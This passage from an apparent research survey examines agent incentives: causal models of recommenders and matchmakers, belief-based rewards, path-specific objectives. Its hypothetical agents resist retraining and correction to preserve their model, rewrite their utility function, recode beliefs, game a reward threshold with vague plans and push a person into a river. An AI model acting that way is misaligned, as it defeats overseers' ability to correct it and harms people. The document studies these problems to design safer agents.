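Tom Everitt, a co-author of both recommender papers, replied in the post's comments. He agreed that a variable can be at risk even if the agent has no control incentive on it, because the agent may influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the score are statistically dependent. He said control incentives concern only an agent's subgoals, which was why he and his co-authors had added "instrumental" to the name. The reply from the post's side was that the problem is more dangerous than a side effect, since shared information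 can make an agent behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

Under the knowledge model, the best action is a mace match, which scores 20. If the player kept the knowledge she would have had after a longsword match, the score would fall to 5, so by Everitt's distinction there is an instrumental control incentive on K. Changing R doesn't affect the score, so there is none on R. The graphical test of Carey and colleagues gives the same result, because a path leads from the choice of opponent to the score through K but not through R. Neither test changes the outcome for the player, who still leaves with an inflated opinion of maces and has spent $15 more than she needed to. Both tests also depend on a diagram, and the data don't determine whether the arrow into purchases should come from R or from K.

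In the same thread, Koen Holtman, who designs agents that plan in deliberately altered models of the world, gave an example where the repair does some good. A recommender chooses five posts, each ending with a link to the next. A user follows a link to a cat post half the time and otherwise leaves. She follows the first link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but if she reads that post, she likes pandas so much that she follows every later panda link. Five cat posts earn an average of 0.97 clicks, and five panda posts earn 2. A recommender scored on her original opinions counts every panda link at 40%, expects 0.66 clicks from pandas, and shows cats. But it has no data on users who read a panda post and kept their original opinion, so the 40% for the later links is an assumption, like the $5 for the mace.

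For the game itself, Holtman proposes treating knowledge the same way as the ranking. His diagram has a node K for knowledge with an arrow into the ranking R, because what a player knows affects how she ranks the weapons. It also keeps a direct arrow from the opponent to purchases, since matches can affect spending in other ways, such as when an opponent steals all her possessions and she has to buy replacements. The designers then compute the score with both R and K at their original values. The mace now earns nothing extra through either variable, whether the ranking model or the knowledge model is right. This combination of values is also an ordinary one, because every player has it before her first match.

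This deals with K only if the designers know that K exists. Other traces of a mace match, such as a new friend who fights with maces, could stand in for the ranking in the same way, and each would need its own node. Holtman points out that a path through a node can always be replaced by a single arrow, or an arrow by such a path, without changing the model's predictions. The number of nodes therefore reflects how much detail somebody chose to include, and the diagram can't show whether any nodes are missing. Each added node also leaves the matchmaker less able to raise sales, and Holtman remarks that it would be less cumbersome to choose opponents at random.

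Training on people with only one exposure, as Carey and colleagues suggested for the recommender, would not help either, because a single mace match is enough to change both variables.

### Total cholesterol

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a variable lumps together things with different effects. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, gives a hypothetical example in which researchers find that people with high total cholesterol get more heart disease, so they recommend diets that lower total cholesterol. They don't know that the total includes both LDL cholesterol, which causes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which prevents it.

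| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In their population, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL, which gives an overall heart disease rate of 48%. The intervention do(total cholesterol = medium) is ambiguous because its effect depends on how a doctor carries it out. Giving everyone high HDL and low LDL would lower the rate to 10%, but giving everyone low HDL and high LDL would raise it to 80%.

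An experiment may not reveal the ambiguity. A randomised trial of one drug would give a single figure, say 10%, without showing that another drug with the same effect on the total could produce 80%. Spirtes and Scheines think it is more honest to report the whole range, put probabilities on the underlying variables, or answer "can't tell".

"Restore her original ranking" is ambiguous in the same way. A player can have the original ranking with sword skills or with mace skills, and the two may lead to different purchases. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, give a condition for ignoring such differences. Under it, doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg of aspirin can all count as "took aspirin" if every dose would have the same outcome for any given person. The ranking meets this condition if the ranking model is true but not if the knowledge model is, so the designers would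 need to know which model is true before using the condition to choose their variables.

Designers can't avoid the ambiguity by always changing exactly one variable, because which actions do that depends on how they describe the system. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes describes two particles by their positions, P₁ and P₂, and then by C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂. Either pair of numbers can be calculated from the other, so both descriptions contain the same facts. If P₁ = 2 and P₂ = 3, then C = 7 and D = 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes both C and D, to 3 and 6. Changing only C, to 4, moves both particles, the first to 0 and the second to 4.

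The positions are a good choice of variables for particles because the particles are in different places and an experimenter can push one without touching the other. Spirtes doubts that this reason carries over to psychological, biological or social variables, which often belong to the same place at the same time. A player's ranking and her skills, for example, are both in her head. Suppose the designers described her by her overall attraction to the mace, k + r, and by how far her opinion exceeds her skill, r − k. After a mace match these are 2 and 0. Resetting the attraction to its original value of 0 while holding the difference fixed gives k = 0 and r = 0. There is plenty of data for that combination, and the repaired score is $5, so the repair now works with the same records and the same player. In effect, the new variables apply Holtman's treatment to both K and R, but the designers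 would need some reason to choose them.

### How Omar tests Sofia's model

The designers would have difficulty settling the matter with better experiments, as a dialogue in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B and proposes a test in which Omar sets B to 5. If she is right, A should keep its usual distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If B causes A instead, the mean of A would shift to 2.5.

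Omar does something, and both distributions change, but B is not fixed at 5. Sofia says he has not carried out the intervention. On his next attempt, B is always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia says he has intervened on A as well and tells him to change only B. He tries again, and now B is always 5 while A has its usual distribution, and Sofia says she was right.

Sofia accepts an action as the intended intervention only if it produces the result she predicted. Her prediction then means only that if Omar fixes B without disturbing A, A will be undisturbed, which is true whether A causes B or B causes A. Jørgensen and colleagues call a rule that links actions in the world to interventions in a model an "interpretation". Sofia's interpretation is circular, because an action counts as a given intervention exactly when it produces the distribution that the model predicts for that intervention. Under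 a circular interpretation, every model that fits the data collected without intervention also passes every experimental test.

Their impossibility result shows how easily this can happen. They list four reasonable requirements for an interpretation, to which we can give short names:

- Matching: if an action produces the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
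- Uniqueness: an action does not count as two interventions with different predicted distributions.
- Independence: whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- No new dependencies: an action that creates statistical dependencies ruled out by the model's graph does not count as an intervention.

Any interpretation that meets all four conditions agrees with the circular one on every action that changes the distribution of the variables. Suppose such an action counts as an intervention d. Because it creates no new dependencies, its results fit the graph, so the model has some intervention b, perhaps on all the variables at once, that predicts exactly these results. If we also consider b, the action still counts as d by independence, and it counts as b by matching. Uniqueness then requires d and b to make the same prediction,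 so an action can count as d only if d correctly predicts its results.

A model can fail a test only if its users give up one of the requirements. In one option that Jørgensen and colleagues examine, users give up matching and accept only interventions that set a variable independently of its usual causes. The paper uses this option to refute a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease. In its version, the heart disease score rises by 2 for each unit of LDL and falls by 1 for each unit of HDL, and the model fitted to undisturbed data predicts a rise of 1/2 per unit of total cholesterol. Adding one unit of LDL raises the score by 2 rather than the predicted 1/2, so the model is wrong. Under the circular interpretation, a defender could reply that this action also changed how heart disease responds to cholesterol and so was not an intervention on total cholesterol alone.

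Another option is to count only the simplest action that has the intended effect. In a study of the effect of smoking, this would exclude participants who took up vigorous exercise to compensate. But this option requires a definition of "simplest". In another of their examples, a person can go to any of three places on the left or three on the right. Of the three on the left, the nearest gives a reward of −1 and the other two give +1. A model predicts that going left earns +1 two thirds of the time. That is correct if the simplest way of going left is to pick one of the three places at random, but wrong if it is to take the fewest steps.

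The mace tutorial raises the same dispute. Suppose 1,000 players take it, and then 400 buy the mace and 600 buy the longsword, spending $11 on average. A supporter of the knowledge model would conclude that skill with the mace leads players to buy it. A supporter of the ranking model could say that the tutorial advertised the mace and changed those 400 players' rankings, so it was not an intervention on knowledge alone. The designers can prevent this reinterpretation by deciding beforehand that a player's ranking is her answer to an in-game question about which weapon is stronger. If the 400 rate the weapons equally and still buy the mace, the ranking model is refuted. But the repaired score would protect only what players say about the weapons, and a player might say they are equal while feeling that the mace is better.

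Experimenters often do without explicit rules because they share conventions about what counts as changing only B. Jørgensen and colleagues see less reason to expect such agreement when a language model proposes the experiments and judges the results that a human reports back. They also conclude that a learned model has no single correct set of causal variables to discover, since different sets can all yield correct predictions about interventions. The same question comes up when researchers match concepts to parts of a neural network.

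### What one player would have spent

Suppose the designers agree on a definition of the ranking and use tutorials to fill the gap in their data. They now know what players with mace skills and the original ranking spend on average, but not what a particular player would have spent after a different match. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained only on factual transitions (records of a situation, an action and its outcome) cannot answer such a question by itself, even with more data or a larger model.

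The proof's basic example also applies to the game. Suppose that spending after either kind of match is spread evenly between $0 and $20. In one world, each player would spend the same amount after either match. In another, the order is reversed, so a player who spends $18 after a longsword match would have spent $2 after a mace match. Each player has only one first match, so the records from the two worlds look identical, which is the same ambiguity as in the example of the lamp with the hidden coin toss.

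Factual data cannot settle a model's counterfactual answers, even if the model generates whole outcomes instead of predicting averages. A model that generates outcomes draws random noise n and computes the outcome with a function T_a that depends on the action a. Given an observed outcome y, it can recover the noise and reuse it for another action a′, which gives the answer T_a′(T_a⁻¹(y)). Suppose the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, and somebody replaces n by 1 − n in the function for a′ only. Outcomes under a′ keep the same distribution, so no test on factual data can detect the change, yet the counterfactual answers are reversed. The theorem covers every relabelling of this kind that leaves the noise distribution unchanged, even for models that reproduce the factual data perfectly.

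Whether this affects an agent depends on how the designers use the answers. A matchmaker scored on average predicted spending needs only averages, which are the same in both worlds. If the designers instead reward it for each player whose purchase is within $1 of what she would have spent after the other match, it would get the maximum score in the first world and almost nothing in the second. The records can't determine which score is correct, so the calculated score depends on how the world model connects the two outcomes. A learner rewarded for a high score would tend towards a model of the first world, by the same inference as before.

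Extra assumptions can close the gap. *Counterfactual World Models* considers a boat pushed off course by an unseen current. If the engine and the current act as separate forces, changing the heading shifts the boat over a short time by nearly the same amount whatever the current is. The counterfactual position is therefore approximately the observed position plus the difference between the model's predictions for the two headings. In four simulated environments, models with this correction explained between 86% and 96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, up from between 38% and 46% without it.

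The correction can fail if the hidden factor multiplies the effect of the action, as when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of the commanded force. A player's reaction to a mace match is probably more like the worn motor than the current, because how much losing to a flashy weapon affects her depends on how impressionable she is. Factual data can sometimes reveal such an interaction, for instance when spending varies much more after one kind of match than after the other. But equal variation does not rule it out. In the world where the order is reversed, spending varies equally after both matches, and the correction's average squared error is four times that of ignoring what the player actually spent.

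## Rewards computed from a belief state that can be recoded

The matchmaker's designers changed the value of one variable in a model of the player. A broader proposal is to compute an agent's entire reward from its model of the world, so that the agent gains nothing by fooling its sensors.

A small grid world by Everitt and colleagues illustrates the problem this is meant to solve. An agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area, but it sees only four squares at a time. It can tape a picture of a diamond over part of its camera lens by visiting a certain tile. It earns the most by covering its view of all four squares with pictures and then going to the goal area.

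Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggests that people can avoid this trap because they care about the things in their mental models. For example, he can't see or hear his dogs, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief. An agent could likewise learn a model of its environment and compute its reward from the model's state. An agent that knew it had taped a picture to its lens would not believe that the goal area contained another diamond.

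### Hibbard's hidden variable

Hibbard gives an example with three on-off variables, s, r and v. The agent sees s and v but not r, and it can replace what it sees with signals of its own. At each step it earns 1 if its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed". This phrase refers to nothing until the agent has a model. During a training period, the agent finds that s and v usually run through a repeating sequence of seven steps. Two on-off variables have only four combinations, so the model needs a third variable to keep track of the sequence, and the phrase then refers to that variable. If the agent faked the signals, it would lose track of r. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard estimates that the agent guesses correctly 99% of the time with real observations and 50% of the time with fake ones.

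The phrase works as a naming rule. Hibbard calls the matching step "binding" and thinks people do something similar when they attach their motives to the part of their world model that represents their mother. For a real agent, the specification might be a person's name, address and photograph. He notes that the binding may fail, and may change as the agent learns, but he does not ask whether the agent could gain by changing it.

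In a variation on his example, one variable flips at random, another is always on, and the agent has a single sensor. While the sensor points at the constant variable, the agent has to guess the random one and is right half the time. If it turns the sensor towards the random variable, it only has to guess the constant one, so it is always right. Its average reward rises from 0.5 to 1, although it has faked nothing and both variables behave as before.

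### One belief in two codes

Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's proposal using belief states. A belief state is the set of numbers that encodes a model's belief, such as a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. A belief-based reward function computes a reward from these numbers.

Two models can represent the same belief in different ways. In Everitt and colleagues' example, one model represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 means that a door is closed, state 2 means that it is open, and the reward is the first number. With the first model, an agent that is 90% sure the door is closed earns 0.9 by leaving it alone. With the second model, the same belief earns 0.1, and being 90% sure the door was open would earn 0.9, so the agent opens the door. Changing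 the representation therefore reverses the best action even though the reward function stays the same.

Either code is valid because the two models can make identical predictions about everything the agent will see, so training for accuracy gives no reason to prefer one order to the other. The reward function implicitly sets the naming rule by treating whatever is in the first position as confidence that the door is closed. Everitt and colleagues point out that the code could change because the agent tampered with its model or just because the model received more training.

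A reward computed from the raw record of actions and observations would avoid this problem, since retraining does not change the record. In principle, it could also deal with the fake diamonds by rewarding the agent only while it follows one approved policy, which in the grid world is to take one step up, one step right and then stop. But anyone who can write down the right policy could program it directly. The belief state has the advantage of condensing a long history into the information the agent uses to plan.

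### Three ways to evaluate the future

If the model is going to change, the designers have to decide which version evaluates the agent's plans. They could score each future moment with the model the agent will have by then. Everitt and colleagues do not work out this case for predictive models, but their treatment of reward functions suggests what would happen. Their standard agent in the example with rocks and diamonds gained by switching the reward function that would later score it. By the same reasoning, if the later model produces the scored beliefs, a causal path runs

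action → later model → later belief state → reward,

and the agent may gain by changing the model.

For example, suppose the agent is 90% sure the door is open, so its current model gives (0.1, 0.9) and a reward of 0.1. Closing the door carries a penalty of 0.3 and would leave the agent 90% sure the door was closed. Triggering a retraining that swaps the two numbers carries a penalty of 0.1.

| Action | Score under the later model | Score under the current model |
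|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Close the door | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Swap the numbers | 0.8 | 0.0 |

An agent scored under the later model swaps the numbers and leaves the door open. Compared with doing nothing, it loses 0.1 for acting and gains 0.8 by redrawing the variables.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a stronger result for agents that can rewrite their utility function, the function that assigns a value to each outcome. If an agent judges every future moment by the utility function it will have then, its best policy is to adopt one that assigns the maximum value to every outcome. They imagine a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. An agent that can only influence its belief code has less freedom, because it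 still needs a code that scores well under the fixed reward function.

The alternative is to evaluate the whole future with the current model. At time t, the agent ranks each policy π by

V(π) = E[R(B_{t+1}) + R(B_{t+2}) + … + R(B_m)],

where m is the last time step and the model from time t produces every belief state B, including those after a retraining. Swapping the numbers then earns nothing, so the agent closes the door.

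This doesn't settle what the agent should expect itself to do after a retraining. The retrained agent will evaluate the future with the model it has then, so it may pursue something different. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency and consider two ways to plan for it.

An agent can anticipate it. The path in the causal influence diagram is then

action now → later model → later action → later belief, as the current model represents it → reward.

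The later model affects what the agent will do, and the present plan depends on that, even though the later model isn't used to evaluate the plan. If retraining would lead the agent to open the door tomorrow, the agent can do better by today's standard if it prevents the retraining. Claim 8 in the paper is that such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model.

An agent can also plan as if its later versions will keep using the current model. The arrow from the later model to the later action then disappears from the diagram, so no path to the reward passes through the later model. According to Claim 9, this agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model. The diagram represents the problem the agent solves, but in reality the retrained model will choose the later actions.

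Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed. If it were not, an agent that anticipates retraining could accept the new code and change the reward function to read the second number instead of the first. That would preserve its objective without preserving its model, and it would be a good repair for a simple swap. But an agent able to make that change might also be able to make more harmful ones.

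The other assumption is that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if an employer inspects the model and cuts the agent's budget after finding something suspicious. The model then affects the budget directly, so even an agent that ignores retraining can have a reason to influence what the inspection finds. This makes it harder to combine Claim 9 with regular checks on what the latents mean.

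### The office assistant over two weeks

These three ways of evaluating the future apply to the assistant whose score depends on whether "decision" means the manager's judgement, J, or the submitted form, C. The naming rule is part of the model here because it determines which latent the reward function receives. Over one week, steering the records towards C yields 850 under the later naming, compared with 100 for business as usual. Under the current naming, steering yields only 50, so it is worse than business as usual whichever assumption the assistant makes about its later versions.

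The two assumptions lead to different results when a second week is included. Suppose an assistant working under C stops caring whether the manager would like its plans, so that on reflection she would approve only 2 of the next 100 instead of 10. Measured by J, the second week is then worth 20 points instead of 100. Suppose also that the records sometimes drift towards C without any steering, and that the assistant can stop the drift by giving up 30 points.

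| Action | Later naming | Current naming, retraining anticipated | Current naming, retraining ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drift: business as usual | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| No drift: steer the records | 1,750 | 70 | 150 |
| Drift: let it happen | 1,800 | 120 | 200 |
| Drift: stop it | 170 | 170 | 170 |

Neither of the two assistants that use the current naming steers the records. When the records drift, the assistant that anticipates retraining gives up reward to stop the drift, while the one that ignores retraining does nothing.

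The calculation works only if it uses the current naming to evaluate both weeks. The weekly rescoring considered earlier rewarded steering because it brought the later naming back into the evaluation.

### Belief states that the reward function misreads

Removing the incentive to change the model does not guarantee that the agent will do its task. Everitt and colleagues warn that the reward function must also interpret the belief states correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent may be able to earn reward by getting into those states.

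Suppose the assistant's reward function counts a plan as approved whenever the model gives at least a 0.5 probability that the manager would approve it. The rule works well on ordinary plans, where the model is nearly certain either way. The assistant then writes 60 plans so vague that the model gives each a probability of exactly 0.5. They earn 600 points, although on average the manager would approve only 30 of them.

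This differs from redrawing because "decision" means J throughout and the model represents J as before. The assistant has changed the plans, so the whole gain comes through the world and the redrawing term is zero. The engineers can find the fault by testing the reward function on vague plans, and the result will stay valid as long as the model does. Everitt and colleagues similarly say that a stable relationship between states and belief states makes the beliefs interpretable, at least in principle. With redrawing, a reward function that passed every test last week can fail this week because its inputs now mean something different.

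The belief state also has to contain the relevant information. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible observation would reveal that progress. In the office example, the clerk's questions reveal the manager's judgement. If the clerk stopped asking and the assistant kept sending messages, J and C would nearly always agree in the data, and a retrained model might keep only one latent for both.

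### The price of keeping the current model

An agent that anticipates retraining resists corrections as well as corruption, as the rock-gathering agent did when it stayed away from its user. Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that such an agent may modify itself to stop learning its goals or exploring its environment, if doing either lowers its expected utility under its current utility function. Even so, they conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if an agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by that function. The later paper on reward tampering is less definite and makes the choice of design depend on whether designers care more about protecting the agent from accidents or about being able to change it.

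Those accidents happen because the assistant ignores retraining. Suppose a supplier's discount means that the assistant gains 1 point, instead of losing 50, by bringing the stationery orders forward. An assistant that ignores retraining expects 201 points over two weeks if it moves the orders and 200 if it doesn't, so it moves them, and the naming shifts to C. It has redrawn "decision" without having any incentive to do so. An assistant that anticipates the shift expects only 101 + 20 = 121 points from moving the orders, so it leaves them alone.

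Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that an ordinary choice of learning algorithm can produce a similar difference. They study agents whose chosen actions may be overridden, such as by a human supervisor or a damaged motor. Q-learning values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent will be able to take it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing ever overrode the agent. The agent therefore doesn't learn to evade its supervisor, but it doesn't learn to protect its motors either. Evolution strategies, which keep whatever policies earn the most reward in practice, can learn to do both. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function too, while some versions of a related algorithm,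 Sarsa, may anticipate them.

An agent that ignores retraining also works against itself. If engineers will swap the two numbers on Monday night, the agent in front of the open door still loses 0.3 reward on Monday by closing it. On Tuesday, the retrained agent loses another 0.3 by opening it again.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to remove the resistance to correction without losing performance. The agent pursues predictions of the reward it would receive if it could prevent updates to its goal without giving up any reward. It does this myopically, without planning to influence later predictions, so it gains nothing by actually preventing an update. With the drifting records, the assistant would predict 200 points whether or not it intervened, so it would have no reason to give up 30 points to stop the drift. Hudson reports that such goals led to corrigible behaviour,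 in which agents accepted correction, both in grid worlds and in language models given the goals in their prompts. But accepting updates does not ensure that they are good, and in the office the drift towards C would arrive through the same records as a genuine correction.

Whichever assumption the agent makes, it acts on the errors in its current model until somebody corrects them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots itself in the head trying to dry its hair. Hibbard concludes that an agent should keep updating its model, and its utility function with it. But he recognises that an agent maximising its current utility function might try to remove those updates from its own design.

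His earlier paper separates the two processes. The agent chooses actions by looking forward with its current model, and improves the model by looking back at its history. An agent cannot use its current model to work out that a different one would predict better, so he does not treat updating the model as an action chosen for its utility. This prevents the agent from selecting a model because it gives higher utility, but the agent can still shape its history, as the assistant does when it brings the stationery orders forward.

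The book suggests learning the initial model before the agent that will use it begins to act. A separate learner watches people interact with simple conversational agents, each of which talks to only one person, and then reports a model. The learner cannot improve its fit to the data by misreporting, because the data already exist. In the office, this would mean settling the meaning of "decision" from records the assistant did not help create. The designers can wait until the model seems accurate enough, but Hibbard does not want them to keep it forever, because he thinks people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world according to values that humanity had outgrown.

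His later design therefore updates both the model and the human values it uses, and adds a filter against manipulation. For each past action, the agent compares how people would rate the results by their values before the action and by their values afterwards. In the strictest version, an action gets no credit if the later values give a higher rating at any point. Both ratings use the environment model from before the action, so the comparison can detect a change in people's values but not a change in the model. The manager's values are the same before and after the stationery orders, so the filter would not catch the steering. Any protection would have to come from scoring the orders with the model from before the assistant moved them.

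## Objectives that hold one part of the state fixed

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a narrower protection than scoring plans with an old model, which keeps the meaning of every variable fixed. The agent gets no credit for gains made through one chosen part of the environment, such as a user's political beliefs. This removes the incentive to influence that part, provided that somebody has already divided the environment into variables, but a different division can bring the incentive back.

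### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the environment into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S. State is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, because it may be unethical for a company to rank them and reward a recommender system for producing the ones it ranks higher.

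Rewards for delicate state can be hard to write for other reasons. If Z is the machinery that computes the reward, an agent that modifies it may also remove the penalty for doing so. If Z is the price of an asset, rewarding an agent for moving it may be illegal. Sometimes the agent's role rules out such a reward, much as judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

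Leaving Z out of the reward function is not enough, as the recommender rewarded for clicks showed.

### How the score works

The path-specific objective compares each action a with a default action ā. It asks how much reward would follow if a had its usual effects on S while Z developed as it would have under ā:

score(a) = U_{π, a, Z_ā}(ε)

Here U is the total reward, π is the policy the agent expects to follow at later steps, and ε is the background conditions. Z_ā is the series of values Z would take under the default action. The full definition also subtracts the return from the default action, but that return is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

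In the causal influence diagram, the method deletes the arrows into later values of Z from the agent's actions and from S. It keeps the arrows out of Z, so the agent still responds to the delicate state. No directed path now leads from the action to the score through Z, so the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive over Z. The same result follows from the definition of the incentive, because every action leads to the same Z in the modified model, and replacing Z with its value under another action therefore cannot change the score.

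The designers need an estimate of Z_ā, and the paper suggests three ways to get one:

- Policy baseline: choose a trustworthy default policy and simulate how Z would develop under it.
- State baseline: write down a rule for how Z normally changes, without simulating a policy.
- Fixed state: assume that Z keeps its current value.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as substitutes when a full simulation isn't possible. With any of the three, the incentive returns if the estimate depends on the agent's action, even indirectly.

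Several earlier designs are special cases that use a fixed state, including the recommender rewarded according to a user's original opinions and an agent that evaluates its future with its current reward function. The method also covers influence on another party's decision. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies it to small signalling games by deleting the arrow from the first player's decision to the second player's. In a war game, the first player then optimizes only the utility that comes directly from its own choice, so it learns to be honest.

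For plans longer than one step, no experiment can measure the score. Suppose an article makes a user stay on a platform longer. She clicks more, which should count, but she also sees more articles that change her preferences, which should not. Computing the score therefore means counting her clicks as if she stayed longer and working out her preferences as if she left at the usual time, and the same user can't do both. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the score can be computed with a simulation or with extra assumptions about the causal model. Either way, it depends on the model, as it did in the weapons game.

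### Barging a person off a path

In the paper's simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes so long that the agent gets a reward of only 1. The short way would give it 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can push her into the river, which earns no reward in itself but opens the short way. Her position is the delicate state, and its two possible values are path and river.

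A standard agent barges her into the river, takes the short way and scores 10. The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as though she stayed on the path, so the short way is worth nothing even after barging. It therefore takes the long way and scores 1.

A penalty would also work in a case this simple. If barging carried a penalty of 11, the standard agent's plan would earn −1 and the long way would be better. Farquhar and colleagues use this penalty only to check the result, since their method is for cases where nobody can write a suitable one.

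The path-specific agent still adapts to changes it did not seek. In one version, it has a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step, so it sometimes barges the person into the river by accident. It then deliberately takes the short way. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty included. An agent that never used the short way would do worse with the penalty included, because it would incur the penalty for its accidents without benefiting from the open path.

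The choice of baseline can matter even here. Suppose the person is about to walk off the path anyway. Under a policy baseline with a harmless default policy, the agent would predict this, so it would wait and earn 10. With a fixed state, it would assume she was never going to move and would take the long way.

The designers also have to keep the same baseline for the whole plan. If they updated it after each step and added up the scores, barging would make "river" the current position, and the short way would earn 10 at the next step. Weekly rescoring of the office assistant failed for the same reason.

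### A separate variable for a clear path

Farquhar and colleagues drew the diagram for this example themselves. The following inference from their method does not appear in the paper.

Suppose the agent learns its own world model, which has one latent for the person's position and another for whether the way is clear. In the original diagram, barging changes her position, and her position determines whether the agent can get past. In the learned model, barging separately moves her and clears the way, and her position has no arrow to the second latent or to the reward. The naming rule still assigns "the person's position" to the right latent, and the designers still declare it delicate, but "the way is clear" now counts as robust.

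To score barging, the designers hold the person's position at "path". In the learned model this doesn't block the way, because barging clears it through a direct arrow. The short way therefore scores 10 again.

| Plan | Actual reward | Score with the original split | Score with the redrawn split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barge, then take the short way | 10 | 0 | 10 |

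The decomposition used for the office assistant gives

10 − 1 = (0 − 1) + (10 − 0) = −1 + 10.

The agent loses 1 by giving up the long way and gains 10 from the redrawing. The graphical test finds no incentive to control the person's position, which is correct for the learned model. The agent does have an incentive to clear the way, which the designers have allowed.

Both models make the same predictions as long as barging always moves the person and nothing else does. Their predictions would differ if the person clung to a railing, because the learned model would predict a clear path when the path was still blocked. They would also differ if the person left when a friend called her, unless the learned model also had an arrow from the call to the clear path. If the data included no such cases, training partly for a high score would favour the model with the direct arrow, as it favoured the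 knowledge model in the weapons game.

### Drifting preferences in a simulated recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a content recommendation simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks choose articles and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users become more likely to return when they click, and more interested in the topics they see. Every 10 steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, assuming that a recommender may win loyalty through good service but should not try to change what people like.

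The researchers ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The networks had a single hidden layer of 100 units and the experiment is from 2022, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to current recommenders.

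Preferences kept drifting under every method, and even random recommendations caused some drift, because seeing a topic in the simulation strengthens a person's taste for it, whether or not the recommender gains from that. An accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like, which strengthens those tastes further.

An earlier remedy by Krueger and colleagues shows the same effect. It moves the recommenders to a different environment at each step, so that they benefit less from their own influence. Drift was lower at first because the recommenders learned more slowly, but it increased later as they became more accurate.

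The results also depend on what "users' preferences" refers to. The simulation has separate preferences for each type of user, but a learned model might have a single latent variable for the current audience's tastes. Suppose one type of user clicks on 80% of football articles, another clicks on 20%, and the audience is split equally between them, so the average is 50%. If the recommender wins the football fans' loyalty until they make up three quarters of the audience, the average rises to 65%, although nobody's tastes have changed.

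A path-specific objective rewards the recommender for this shift if it fixes each type's preferences, but not if it fixes the audience's average preferences. Farquhar and colleagues would accept the shift because they treat loyalty as robust, but designers who wanted to prevent it would have to fix the average instead.

### Stability

Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the agent's side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call delicate state stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart easily under the right pressure in the right places, but survives random fumbling or even use as a mallet.

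Similarly, software that makes users type "Delete my repo" before deleting their work prevents accidents but does not stop a malicious person. The path-specific objective suits systems that are safe from accidents but vulnerable to deliberate attack. Preferences in the recommender simulation did not meet this condition.

Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a system is stable, though a single example can prove that it is unstable. By definition, some behaviour can damage manipulable state, and an agent might behave that way without being rewarded for the damage. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for components that designers can isolate, such as the implementation of a reward function, or for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides.

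Even political preferences could be unstable if the articles that best suit a user's present views also radicalise her. The recommender would choose them for their immediate appeal and change her views as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues connect this case to the statistical dependence that Armstrong and Gorman found in the weapons game. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* counts such cases as incentives for influence, even if the agent isn't trying to change anyone, because successful optimisation will still change people.

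Designers could instead penalise the agent for changing preferences. Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that an agent with this penalty tries not to influence preferences, whereas an agent with a path-specific objective just doesn't try to influence them. The penalised agent may therefore prevent a user from developing new interests, since those would count as a change. But the path-specific objective does nothing about echo chambers, and adding the penalty to deal with them would bring back some of the bad incentives. Ward and colleagues leave for future work how much path-specific objectives reduce manipulation in practice.

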